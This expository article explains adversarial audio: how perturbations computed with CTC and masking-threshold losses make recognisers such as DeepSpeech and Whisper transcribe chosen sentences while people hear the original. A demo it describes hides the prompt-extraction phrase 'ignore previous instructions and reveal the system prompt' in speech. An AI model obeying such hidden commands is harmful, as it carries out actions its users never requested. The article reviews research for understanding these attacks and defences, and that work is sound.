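# Adversarial audio: sounds that fool machine listeners and sounds aimed at people

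## How machines and people hear

Adversarial audio is sound computed to make a machine hear something different from what a person hears. The machine is most often a speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text for voice assistants, captions and dictation. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added a faint sound to a recording of the sentence "without the dataset the article is useless". A person still hears that sentence, with a slight distortion noticeable only on close listening. Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser transcribed it as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The web page of the same name, where they published the recordings, also has a four-second clip from a Bach cello suite. DeepSpeech found no speech in the original clip and transcribed an altered copy as "speech can be embedded in music".

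People and machines process the same sound differently, and this creates two problems. Someone can build a sound that a machine gets wrong while people nearby notice little or nothing. Someone can also use a machine to direct sound at people, whether to make them mishear a word, imitate a voice they trust, sway them or hurt them. Both problems depend on how a computer turns sound into numbers, how the ear turns it into nerve signals, and how much information is lost in each conversion.

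### Sound as a list of numbers

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns this variation into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals (sampling) and rounds each measurement to a whole number (quantisation). Speech from a microphone often has 16,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit value between −32,768 and 32,767. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a recording can hold no frequency above half its sampling rate, because a wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for the positive half and one for the negative half. At 16,000 samples a second, the limit is 8,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Telephone networks cut speech off at 4,000 Hz, although speech carries information up to about 10,000 Hz. Sampled 16,000 times a second, the four-second Bach clip is a list of 64,000 whole numbers, and an attacker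 who has the file can alter each one separately.

Speech sounds differ mainly in the frequencies they contain, which a plot of pressure against time shows poorly. Fourier analysis splits a complex wave into a sum of pure tones, and the strengths of those tones at one moment form a spectrum. A spectrogram sets many spectra side by side, with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis, and darker points for stronger tones. Vowels appear as dark bars at frequencies that the mouth and throat amplify. In a recording of "she just had a baby" that Jurafsky and Martin analyse, the two lowest bars are near 930 and 1,860 Hz for the vowel of "had", and near 540 and 2,581 Hz for the vowel of "she".

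Decibels (dB) express a ratio on a logarithmic scale, on which every 20 dB stands for a factor of ten in amplitude. Research on adversarial audio usually compares the perturbation, the added sound δ, with the carrier, the ordinary recording *x* in which it is placed. Carlini and Wagner compared the largest sample of each:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

Carlini and Wagner measured the peak of the perturbation relative to that of the carrier in decibels, where a negative value means that the perturbation is quieter. In their main experiment, the perturbation averaged −31 dB, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth of the carrier's. They compared this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The values varied widely, with 95% between −45 dB and −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the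 carrier's, and a careful listener would probably notice it. The measure also ignores pitch and timing, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that it may be imperfect.

Sound pressure level (SPL) uses the same scale with a fixed reference, a pressure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ pascals, which is roughly the quietest sound a person can hear:

$$L = 20\log_{10}\frac{p_{\mathrm{rms}}}{2\times10^{-5}\ \mathrm{Pa}}$$

Here *p*<sub>rms</sub> is the root mean square of the pressure, a kind of average over time. A recording has a sound pressure level only when a loudspeaker plays it, and that level depends on the volume setting and the distance to the listener. Suppose the speech in an adversarial recording reaches a listener at 65 dB SPL and the perturbation is 31 dB lower, at roughly 34 dB SPL. Turning the volume up by 20 dB raises the speech to 85 dB SPL and the perturbation to 54 dB SPL, but the ratio between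 them does not change. Whether one sound can mask another depends largely on this ratio, while the risk to an ear depends on the level in the air and how long the sound lasts.

### From samples to text

A typical recogniser first cuts the samples into short overlapping pieces called frames. Each frame lasts 25 milliseconds (400 samples at the usual rate), and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds. Within so short a stretch the sound hardly changes, so one spectrum describes it well enough. The software then pools the energy of that spectrum into perhaps 80 or 128 frequency bands. It spaces the bands along the mel scale, a scale of pitch on which equal steps sound equally large to listeners:

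$$\mathrm{mel}(f) = 1127\ln\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

The step from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz spans about 521 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 138. The bands therefore lie close together at low frequencies, where most of the information about vowels is, and far apart at high ones. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, because people respond to ratios of intensity and because a logarithm makes the numbers less sensitive to the speaker's distance from the microphone. These numbers are the recogniser's features. They omit some information in the waveform, including the exact alignment of the tones within a frame, so different waveforms can yield nearly the same features.

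A neural network turns the features into evidence about letters or words, and a decoder turns that evidence into text. DeepSpeech used 50 frames a second, and for each frame its network gave a probability to every letter, to the space and to a special blank symbol. The decoder looked for a likely sequence of symbols, merged repeated letters and then deleted the blanks, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" became "abb". A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol at every frame, while a beam-search decoder keeps several candidate texts before it chooses one. Developers train such a network with a loss function, a number that measures how far its output is from the right text, and an attacker can use the same number to move the output towards a wrong text.

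Newer recognisers have a different layout. The recognition chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser whose second version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. Whisper processes sound in 30-second stretches, each divided into 3,000 frames. Its first layers reduce these to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, and an encoder reworks the vectors so that each can reflect the whole stretch. The decoder then writes the text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the encoded sound and the text so far. Some other systems, such as HuBERT, learn their own features from the raw samples instead of using hand-designed ones.

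The decoder learns which words tend to follow others, so it can write words that the sound does not support. Whisper's developers noticed during early work that it often transcribed plausible but wrong guesses at speakers' names. Many transcripts in its training data included the speaker's name, and the model had learned to supply one.

These systems do well on ordinary speech. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates for the best systems of about 2023–24: 1.4% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Nobody designed the speech in these test sets to cause errors, so low error rates on them don't show that a system will correctly handle sounds that someone has searched for because they cause errors.

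An audio language model is a large language model that takes sound as input directly, without a separate transcript. Whisper's decoder is a small step towards this, since it is a language model conditioned on sound, and a marker in its input determines whether it transcribes or translates. An audio language model can also answer a spoken question, describe a noise, summarise a meeting or carry out a spoken request. Developers feed sound into these models in several ways, but the main difference for an attacker is in the output. A successful attack can cause a wrong answer or an unwanted action, rather than just the wrong transcript it would cause in a recogniser, and there may be no intermediate text for anyone to check.

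### The same speech in the ear

A young person with healthy hearing can detect frequencies from about 20 to 20,000 Hz, well above the 8,000 Hz ceiling of most recognisers' recordings. *Intrinsic Noise Improves Speech Recognition in a Computational Model* gives the complete range needed to understand speech as 100 to 10,000 Hz. The cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, handles sound levels from 0 to 120 dB SPL, a millionfold range of pressure, according to *A FPGA Implementation of the CAR-FAC Cochlear Model*.

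The cochlea does roughly what the first stages of a recogniser do. Different places along it respond best to different frequencies, and researchers usually model it as a bank of overlapping filters, each passing a narrow band. More than 3,000 inner hair cells turn the cochlea's vibrations into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. A recogniser's mel bands are a crude copy of this arrangement and leave out one of its most important effects.

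That effect is auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible when the two are close in pitch or time. Suppose a person in a silent room can just hear a cat scratching a post at 10 dB SPL. With a vacuum cleaner running, the scratching may have to reach 26 dB SPL before the person notices it, a masking effect of 16 dB. Masking is strongest when the two sounds share a frequency and weakens as their frequencies move apart. To map it, experimenters play a quiet tone at a fixed pitch together with a louder sound, vary the louder sound's frequency, and record when the listener can no longer hear the tone. *PsyAcoustX*, a description of software for such experiments, explains how to estimate the width of the ear's filter at that pitch from the resulting curve.

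A loud sound can also mask a quieter one that comes after it, though *Thalamic gating contributes to forward suppression in the auditory cortex* notes that this is rare when more than about 200 milliseconds separate them. In backward masking, the loud sound covers a quieter one that came just before it. *Self-generated sounds of locomotion and ventilation* reports that this effect shrinks with practice, as listeners who hear the same pattern repeatedly learn to pick out the signal.

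The usual feature computation does not model masking, so a recogniser can register a faint tone that a louder one beside it hides from the ear. The faint tone still changes the values in its own frequency band, and if that band was nearly silent before, the logarithm makes the change large. Because masking depends on the surrounding sound, a single decibel figure is a poor guide to whether people will notice a perturbation. The same perturbation at −31 dB may be inaudible under a vowel and noticeable in a pause.

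Listeners filter sound and also use context to fill gaps in it. *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* recounts a classic experiment in which the psychologist Richard Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Participants reported that all the speech sounds were there, and they could not say exactly where the cough had come. Tones, buzzes and noise work as well as coughs, but people hear a silent gap as a gap.

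The context can even come after the missing sound. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories* describes an experiment in which Warren and Sherman replaced the "v" in "delivery" and the "b" in "deliberation" with noise. The two words sound almost the same up to that consonant, and what came after the noise determined which consonant people heard. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* reports recordings made directly from the brain surface while people listened to such words. Auditory cortex on both sides restored the missing sound as the word went by, so listeners were not working the word out afterwards from a sound they knew to be incomplete. Earlier activity in a language area of the left frontal cortex predicted which word the person would later report.

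Whisper's invented names look superficially similar, because in both cases learned expectations fill in something missing from the signal. But the expectations and the errors are different.

### Describing an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output while a person notices little or no change. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to a carrier *x* and plays or submits *x* + δ. A targeted attack must produce one output chosen in advance, and Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. An untargeted attack only has to cause an error. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on speech recognisers mostly uninteresting, because turning "sentence" into the misspelling "sentense" gains an attacker little.

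That judgement fits single misspellings better than transcripts that are mostly wrong. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker wants as many wrong words as possible while a person still hears the original speech at good quality. A transcript with most of its words wrong is useless to whoever relied on it. The attack alters an internal description of the speech and then resynthesises the whole recording from it, so it only loosely counts as an added sound.

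Three questions help to place any attack: who controls the input, what they know of the model, and who else is listening.

People who try to fool a machine listener differ in how much they control the sound it receives. Carlini and Wagner gave their audio files directly to DeepSpeech, so they controlled every sample. Their recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Someone who can only play sound into a room has much less control, because other people's speech mixes with the sound and the room itself changes it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reflects this difference by sorting attacks on listening systems into digital and physical ones. Speakers themselves, not only intruders, might use such methods to keep a conversation out of an automatic transcript, since Carlini and Wagner could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence.

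A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how every sample affects the output, while a black-box attacker has access to the model's outputs at most. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) observes that production systems rarely expose their internals, and treats white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. However, only the best possible white-box attack sets that bound, and a published one may fall short of it. Many real cases lie between full knowledge and none. The attacker in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* has no access to the target, but has full access to a public stand-in model and relies on the two making similar mistakes. Devil's Whisper, an attack included in the 2026 survey, combines a stronger recogniser that the attackers knew fully with a substitute model that they built from the target's answers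 to queries.

How much an attacker has to hide depends on who can hear the sound. If software processes a file that nobody plays, a crude and noisy perturbation is enough. In earlier work, Carlini and other colleagues made voice commands that sounded like noise to people. A bystander would not have understood them but could easily have wondered what the noise was. A recording that passes for ordinary speech or music avoids that suspicion, but the perturbation must stay within a much tighter limit. When the target is a human listener, the attack does not need to fool a model. The attacker has no parameters to consult and must rely on general knowledge of masking, how people fill gaps in what they hear, and whose voices they trust.

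## Computing a recording that a machine transcribes as another sentence

To make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as a chosen sentence, an attacker has to find a version that sounds almost like the original but produces that transcription. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples with 65,536 possible values each, so trial and error is hopeless. The attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples* instead searches the way developers train a network, by having a computer lower a single number in many small steps.

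### The optimisation problem

Carlini and Wagner started from the most direct statement of the task. Given a carrier *x* and a target sentence *t*, find the quietest perturbation δ for which the recogniser's transcript of *x* + δ is exactly *t*. In this form the problem gives a computer nothing to work with. The transcript either matches or it does not, and most small changes to the samples leave it as it was, so there is no sign of which changes help. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty ℓ, which shrinks as the target sentence becomes more probable:

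$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad dB_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

The first term is the sum of the squares of all the added samples, and the second is the penalty for a wrong transcript. The constant *c* balances the two. The cap τ limits the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the carrier, in the decibels defined earlier. The attacker starts with a high cap. Each time the search finds a perturbation that produces the target, the attacker lowers the cap and continues from there, until the search finds no further solution.

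The method caps the peak because minimising it directly works poorly. When Carlini and Wagner tried, the search often oscillated around a solution without settling, probably because the peak depends on one sample at a time, so lowering that sample just makes another the loudest. The sum of squares depends on every sample and changes smoothly.

Each step of the search uses the gradient, a list of how much the total would change if each sample rose slightly. The samples pass through Fourier analysis, pooling into mel bands, a logarithm and the layers of the network before the penalty is calculated. Each of these stages has a known rate of change, so an attacker can compute the gradient by using the chain rule to multiply the rates together, from the penalty back to the raw samples. Developers do almost the same in training, but they adjust the network's parameters instead of the recording.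 Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole clip at once. Earlier researchers, who built noise-like voice commands, had found it hard to work back through the feature computation and constructed their sounds one frame at a time.

One step along the gradient is often enough to make an image classifier err, but it was not enough to make DeepSpeech output the target sentence. Moving in that direction lowered the penalty quickly at first, but the penalty then flattened out far short of the target because the feature computation and the network's many layers make the response nonlinear. Recomputing the gradient after every small step did lead to the target. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps, which took about an hour on one graphics card of the time, and reduced this to a few minutes per clip by computing ten clips at once.

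### The CTC loss

The penalty has to be one number for a whole sentence, but DeepSpeech gives probabilities for one symbol per frame, with no indication of which frames belong to which letter. Its developers trained it with a loss function called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which deals with this by summing over all alignments, meaning all the ways of spreading the letters over the frames:

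$$\text{CTC-Loss} = -\log \sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\;\prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here π is one alignment, *y* is the probability the network gives to that alignment's symbol at frame *i*, and Π(*t*) contains every symbol sequence that becomes *t* once the decoder merges repeats and deletes blanks.

Take a recording of two frames. In the first, the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, and in the second it gives each of them 0.5. Three alignments produce the phrase "a":

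- "a, a" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "a, blank" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "blank, a" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The phrase therefore has probability 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of two blanks, which give an empty transcript. If an attacker alters the sound so that the probability of "a" rises to 0.6 in the second frame as well, the phrase's probability rises to 0.84 and the loss drops to 0.17. A real sentence has too many alignments to list, but an algorithm that reuses partial sums can compute their total probability quickly.

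CTC loss is an inefficient objective for an attacker. It reaches zero only when the target has a probability of one, but the decoder outputs the target as soon as it is more probable than every other text. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, DeepSpeech output the target once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000. Lowering the loss further makes the perturbation louder without changing the transcript. If the transcript is "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", minimising the loss still makes the "A" more like an "A", even though it is already transcribed correctly.

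Their refined attack fixes one alignment, taken from a first successful attack, and penalises a frame only while a wrong symbol is ahead of the right one:

$$\ell(y,t)=\max\Big(\max_{t'\neq t} y_{t'}-y_t,\;0\Big)$$

(The published formula reverses the two terms, which contradicts the description beside it.) Each frame also gets its own constant *c*, because some letters are harder to produce than others and a single constant would have to suit the hardest. The refined attack needs less added sound, but it works reliably only against a greedy decoder, which picks the most probable symbol in each frame. Those symbols don't always form the most probable text. If "a" has probability 0.4 in both frames of the small example, the most probable single alignment is two blanks, at 0.36, so a greedy decoder outputs nothing, even though the three alignments of "a" add up to 0.64. A beam-search decoder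 weighs several alignments together, and it often transcribed the refined recordings as text close to the target but not identical to it.

### What the attack achieved

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers, and chose ten wrong sentences at random for each. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The same method also did several other things, at different costs in loudness:

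| Task | Mean distortion | Perturbation's peak as a share of the carrier's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to another sentence, refined loss, greedy decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Making the machine transcribe speech as silence takes by far the least distortion. Carlini and Wagner use this to explain why a long clip is easier to attack than a short one. A long clip already contains many sounds, and the attacker can suppress those that do not fit the target, while in a short clip the attacker has to create letters that were not there. Each extra character in the target adds about 0.1 dB of distortion.

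They describe the distortion needed for music as slightly larger than for speech, but the 11 dB gap is a factor of about 3.5 in amplitude, and the search needed 20,000 steps. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters a second, one for each frame. English spoken at 150 words a minute comes to about 15 characters a second, so a short clip can carry far more text than anyone could speak in that time.

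These results overturned a recent conclusion by Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), who had attacked a recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2 in *Houdini* and found targeted attacks much harder on speech than on images. Their method directly optimises the word error rate, the share of words that a recogniser gets wrong. That rate is based on a count and has no gradient, so they multiplied it by a smooth factor that reflects how much higher the network scores one text than another.

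Houdini worked well as an untargeted attack. At the faintest distortion tested, it caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack through CTC loss. In a listening test with about 100 people, participants could tell only 53.73% of the altered recordings from the originals, against 50% for guessing. But when Cisse and colleagues chose the output in advance, they came close only with phrases that sounded like the original. They tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded less like the original, the transcript was wrong but did not resemble the target. Carlini and Wagner attacked a different network, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the difficulty came more from Houdini's method than from speech.

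Carlini and Wagner's attack required access to every parameter of the model, and the recogniser had to receive the file sample for sample. Random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech destroyed the target sentence. They could make a recording withstand such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, and withstand MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder. The attack also failed when the recording was played through a loudspeaker. Later attacks, such as the one in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), address this by simulating the room during the search.

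### Attacks on Whisper

DeepSpeech is an old recogniser. Whisper's decoder writes its text piece by piece, so there are no alignments to sum over. The natural penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target sentence, which is a sum over its pieces:

$$\ell(x+\delta,\,t) = -\sum_i \log p\,(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\; x+\delta)$$

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tried Carlini and Wagner's attack with this penalty and found that it worked poorly. The first piece of text was the hardest to change, so they doubled its weight. With that adjustment, they made Whisper transcribe audiobook clips as "OK Google, browse to evil.com".

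They measured loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation over the whole recording and is positive when the speech is stronger. On the four English-only versions of Whisper, the attack succeeded on 76% to 100% of clips at an average SNR of about 39 to 41 dB. On the five multilingual versions, it succeeded on 53% to 82%, and the perturbations were louder, with the average SNR falling to 26.6 dB for the largest model. The attack always succeeded on an older recogniser tested for comparison, so Whisper is somewhat more resistant. But the test had only 17 clips, and the gap between 53% and 82% is five clips. They also stated that an attack counted only if its SNR exceeded 30 dB, which seems to conflict with the averages for the two largest multilingual models.

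Multilingual Whisper identifies the language before it transcribes, which gives attackers another weak point. Olivier and Raj altered recordings, at an SNR of 45 dB, so that the medium-sized model misidentified the language. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the word error rate rose above 100%, which is possible because invented words also count as errors. The output was mostly a meaningless mixture of two languages. Transcription of Italian, which was better represented in Whisper's training data, degraded less.

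More recent work gives stronger evidence that targeted attacks succeed. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on four types of recogniser, including Whisper, using 100 audiobook clips, each with a different target sentence. They trained three copies of each type, using a different number format for each copy. Two copies of Whisper transcribed all 100 clips exactly as the target sentences, and the third did so for 92.

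The same experiment shows that a perturbation can fail after a small change to the model it was made for. A computer can store the numbers inside a network in 32 bits or in either of two common 16-bit formats, and the choice affects only how it rounds them. Whisper's error rate on clean recordings of ordinary speech was about 2% in all three formats. But when Pizarro and colleagues built the adversarial recordings against a 32-bit Whisper and ran the same model in 16 bits, 72 of the 100 missed the target in one format and 61 in the other. Changing the format gives little protection against an attacker who expects it. In tests on German speech, perturbations optimised for all three formats at once succeeded every time.

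*Producing adversarial audio*, an undated web demonstration, uses a basic attack to make a small version of Whisper transcribe a spoken sentence as an instruction to ignore previous instructions and reveal the system prompt. The change is audible, but most listeners would still write down the original words. A longer target came out garbled. The alterations were concentrated in the gaps between words, where the logarithm in Whisper's features magnifies them and no speech masks them. This is a reason for later attacks to shape the perturbation by auditory masking instead of a single decibel limit.

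### Disrupting speech as it happens

All these attacks start from a finished recording. Someone disturbing the transcription of a live conversation has to play the perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used the language model Llama 3 to guess those words. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of an utterance, and Llama 3 continues the text. A second network, trained in advance with full access to the target recogniser, turns the sound and the text into three seconds of perturbation.

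The attack is untargeted and works against wav2vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that learns its own features from raw audio samples. At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the recogniser's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%. An otherwise identical attack that received no text raised it to 15.2%, and a reimplementation of the best earlier live attack raised it to 12.2%.

The headline figure applies only if the perturbation begins the instant the listening stops, but Xie and colleagues report that their system needs about 0.6 seconds to produce it. With a half-second delay, the same configuration reached 16.3%, less than the 19.6% of the version without text. At other listening times, the text still helped at that delay, by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

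It is also unclear how much the guessing contributes. When Xie and colleagues replaced the language model's guesses with the recogniser's transcript of the words that followed, the error rate at zero delay fell to 23.5%. So the text makes the attack stronger, but apparently not because it is accurate. Their comparison attack, which had access to the whole recording and could compute gradients on it, reached only 17%. An attacker with that much information should do at least as well as one who has to guess, so the comparison attack was probably weak. The perturbations had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, which the second network had not been trained against.

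### Noisy speech and crafted noise

Recent recognisers cope well with ordinary noise. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports error rates of about 5% for both models in its title on clean audiobook recordings mixed with music or noise as strong as the speech. This robustness does not guarantee that a recogniser will withstand a perturbation a thousand times weaker that is computed to change its transcript.

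A rough calculation shows why random noise may need far more energy than crafted noise to have the same effect. A five-second clip can be treated as a point in a space with 80,000 dimensions, one for each sample. Suppose the recogniser's output is most sensitive to movement in one particular direction. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over all directions, so on average only 1/80,000 of it falls along that one, while crafted noise can put all its energy there. To move the clip equally far in that direction, random noise would need 80,000 times the energy, or 49 dB more. A real recogniser does not respond so simply, as the failure of single-step attacks shows, but measurements also find a large difference. Olivier and Raj found that white noise as strong as the speech gave the largest Whisper model an error rate of 32.6%, while an untargeted perturbation with a ten-thousandth of the speech's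 energy gave it 34.1%.

They also compared Whisper with an older recogniser trained only on audiobooks. Under white noise, the older model got 89% of words wrong, while a Whisper model of similar size and accuracy got 52% wrong. Under crafted noise at 40 dB, the figures were 63% and 62%. Whisper's large and varied training data had helped a great deal against white noise but hardly at all against crafted noise.

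Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested many more recognisers and found the order partly reversed. The large Whisper model coped best on average with ordinary disturbances such as street noise, echo and accents, and the large wav2vec 2.0 model did much worse. But noise crafted for each recording raised the word error rate by 54 percentage points for Whisper, 31 for wav2vec 2.0, and 62 to 71 for earlier Canary and Parakeet models. Larger models tended to lose less accuracy than smaller ones under both ordinary and crafted noise.

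These were untargeted attacks, and an attacker can still make a model that loses fewer words transcribe a chosen sentence. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four recognisers with and without added background noise and echo, then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack 300 times on each version. They concluded that noisy training improves resistance. In their clearest case, it cut the attack's success rate from 88.3% to 74.0% and the model's error rate on noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5%. The attack still succeeded every time on their wav2vec and transformer models, but noisy training had barely improved those models' accuracy in noise. The results are therefore compatible with a real but modest link between accuracy in noise and resistance to targeted attacks.

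The differences between designs were much larger than the effect of noisy training. Without that training, three of the four recognisers had almost the same error rate on noisy speech, about 20% of words. To make these three output a chosen sentence, Pizzi and colleagues needed perturbations that averaged 27 dB below the speech for one, 42 dB for another and 56 dB for the third. The most resistant of the three required a perturbation with 28 times the amplitude needed for the least resistant, a difference that testing them on noisy speech would not have shown.

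## Hiding the added sound from human ears

Capping the loudness of a perturbation does not make it inaudible. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played listeners one recording at a time and asked whether it contained any background noise. Listeners said yes for 19% of unaltered recordings and 66% of recordings altered with Carlini and Wagner's method.

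That method caps the loudest sample in the whole clip, so the perturbation is about as strong in pauses, where no speech covers it, as in vowels. Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out a related weakness of the signal-to-noise ratio in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. Noise that blends into the background can go unnoticed even at a low ratio, while noise concentrated in one short stretch can stand out even when the ratio for the whole recording is high.

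### The masking threshold

Audio compression relies on auditory masking to discard sounds that people would not hear, and the MPEG audio standard includes a model for estimating which sounds those are. An attacker can use the same kind of model to find where people will not hear added sound. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) takes its model directly from the standard, and Qin and colleagues used a similar one.

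Their calculation splits the carrier into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and computes a spectrum for each. It shifts the decibel scale so that the carrier's strongest component is at 96 dB. This assumes a playback level, since the attacker cannot know how loudly anyone will play the recording. The software then searches each spectrum for maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. A masker must be a local peak, be louder than the faintest sound people can hear at that frequency, and be the strongest component within half a Bark on either side. The Bark scale measures frequency in steps that match the ear's filters.

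Each masker hides quieter sounds near it in frequency, up to a level that falls as they get further from it. Combining these limits with the threshold of hearing in silence gives the masking threshold, θ<sub>x</sub>(k), the loudest an added sound can be in frequency band *k* while the carrier still hides it. The threshold depends only on the carrier, so the attacker computes it once, before the search begins.

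The loss function has two parts:

$$\ell(x,\delta,t)=\ell_{net}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\alpha\cdot\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\;0\}$$

The first part shrinks as the recogniser *f* comes closer to outputting the target sentence *t*. The second part is the average amount by which the perturbation's level in each band, p̄<sub>δ</sub>(k), exceeds the threshold. *N* is the window length. If the threshold in some band is 40 dB, a perturbation at 46 dB adds 6 to the sum, while one at 39 dB or 10 dB adds nothing. The attacker therefore gains nothing by making the perturbation quieter than the threshold, and can add a lot of sound close to a loud vowel's frequencies.

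Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimise both parts of the loss from the start, because a large perturbation is difficult to push below the masking threshold while it also has to fool the network. They split the search into two stages. In the first, they set α, the weight on the masking penalty, to zero and looked for a small perturbation under an ordinary loudness cap, as Carlini and Wagner had done. In the second, they removed the cap and set α to a small value. Every 20 steps they raised α if the recording still produced the target, and every 50 steps they lowered α if it did not.

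In a test on 1,000 audiobook clips, each with a different target sentence, the attack made Lingvo, a neural recogniser, output the target sentence every time. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed simple check questions. Participants wore headphones and could replay the recordings. Each of them answered one of three questions for 20 clips or pairs of clips:

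| Listeners' answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the unaltered clip as the more natural of two | 50% expected from guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Judged a clip identical to the unaltered one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard a single clip, the difference between 23% and 19% was small enough to be chance. This test is the most realistic of the three, because the victim of an attack does not usually have the original to compare. When listeners did have the original, they picked it out two times in three, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for these recordings. They also became about 3% better at telling the clips apart in the second half of the session, which suggests that people can learn what to listen for.

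Some of the perturbation might be audible because the penalty discourages sound above the threshold without forbidding it, and the threshold comes from a general model of hearing that won't fit every listener. Timing may also matter. A window that spans the end of a vowel and the start of a pause gets one threshold for all 128 milliseconds, so part of the perturbation can spill into the pause.

The effect also became much weaker when Qin and colleagues strengthened the perturbations to survive the echoes of simulated rooms. Despite the masking penalty, listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings, and the attack worked only about half the time. Listeners reported noise in 6% of the unaltered clips, down from 19% in the earlier test. Qin and colleagues think these clips sounded cleaner in contrast to the obviously noisy ones, which would make reports of noise depend partly on what else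 people have just heard. Seven years later, *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* still describes attacks through loudspeakers as typically detectable by ear.

A year earlier, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr and colleagues, 2018) described an attack based on a model of hearing. The attack targeted Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. Qin and colleagues did not compare their attack directly with this one because the recognisers were so different.

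The two teams also made different claims about listeners. Schönherr and colleagues report that nobody could hear the hidden text and that people understood the original speech as well as before. A recording could meet both conditions and still have an obvious hiss. Qin and colleagues asked about the hiss, but none of their three questions tested whether listeners could hear any of the hidden sentence.

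Masking can hide attacks on other audio software too. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) applies it to four programs that remove noise from speech. An attack with full access to the models made all four turn intelligible recordings into gibberish, and it worked about equally well with and without ordinary background noise. Defenders can also use a hearing model to remove sounds that people can't hear from a recording before a recogniser processes it.

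### Commands that sound like noise

Some attackers disguise a perturbation as a room's echo, and others send commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. An older approach leaves the sound audible but relies on people not understanding it. Carlini and other colleagues used it in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) against Sphinx, an older recogniser with no neural network. The attack plays a burst of garbled noise without a carrier, and Sphinx transcribes it as a command.

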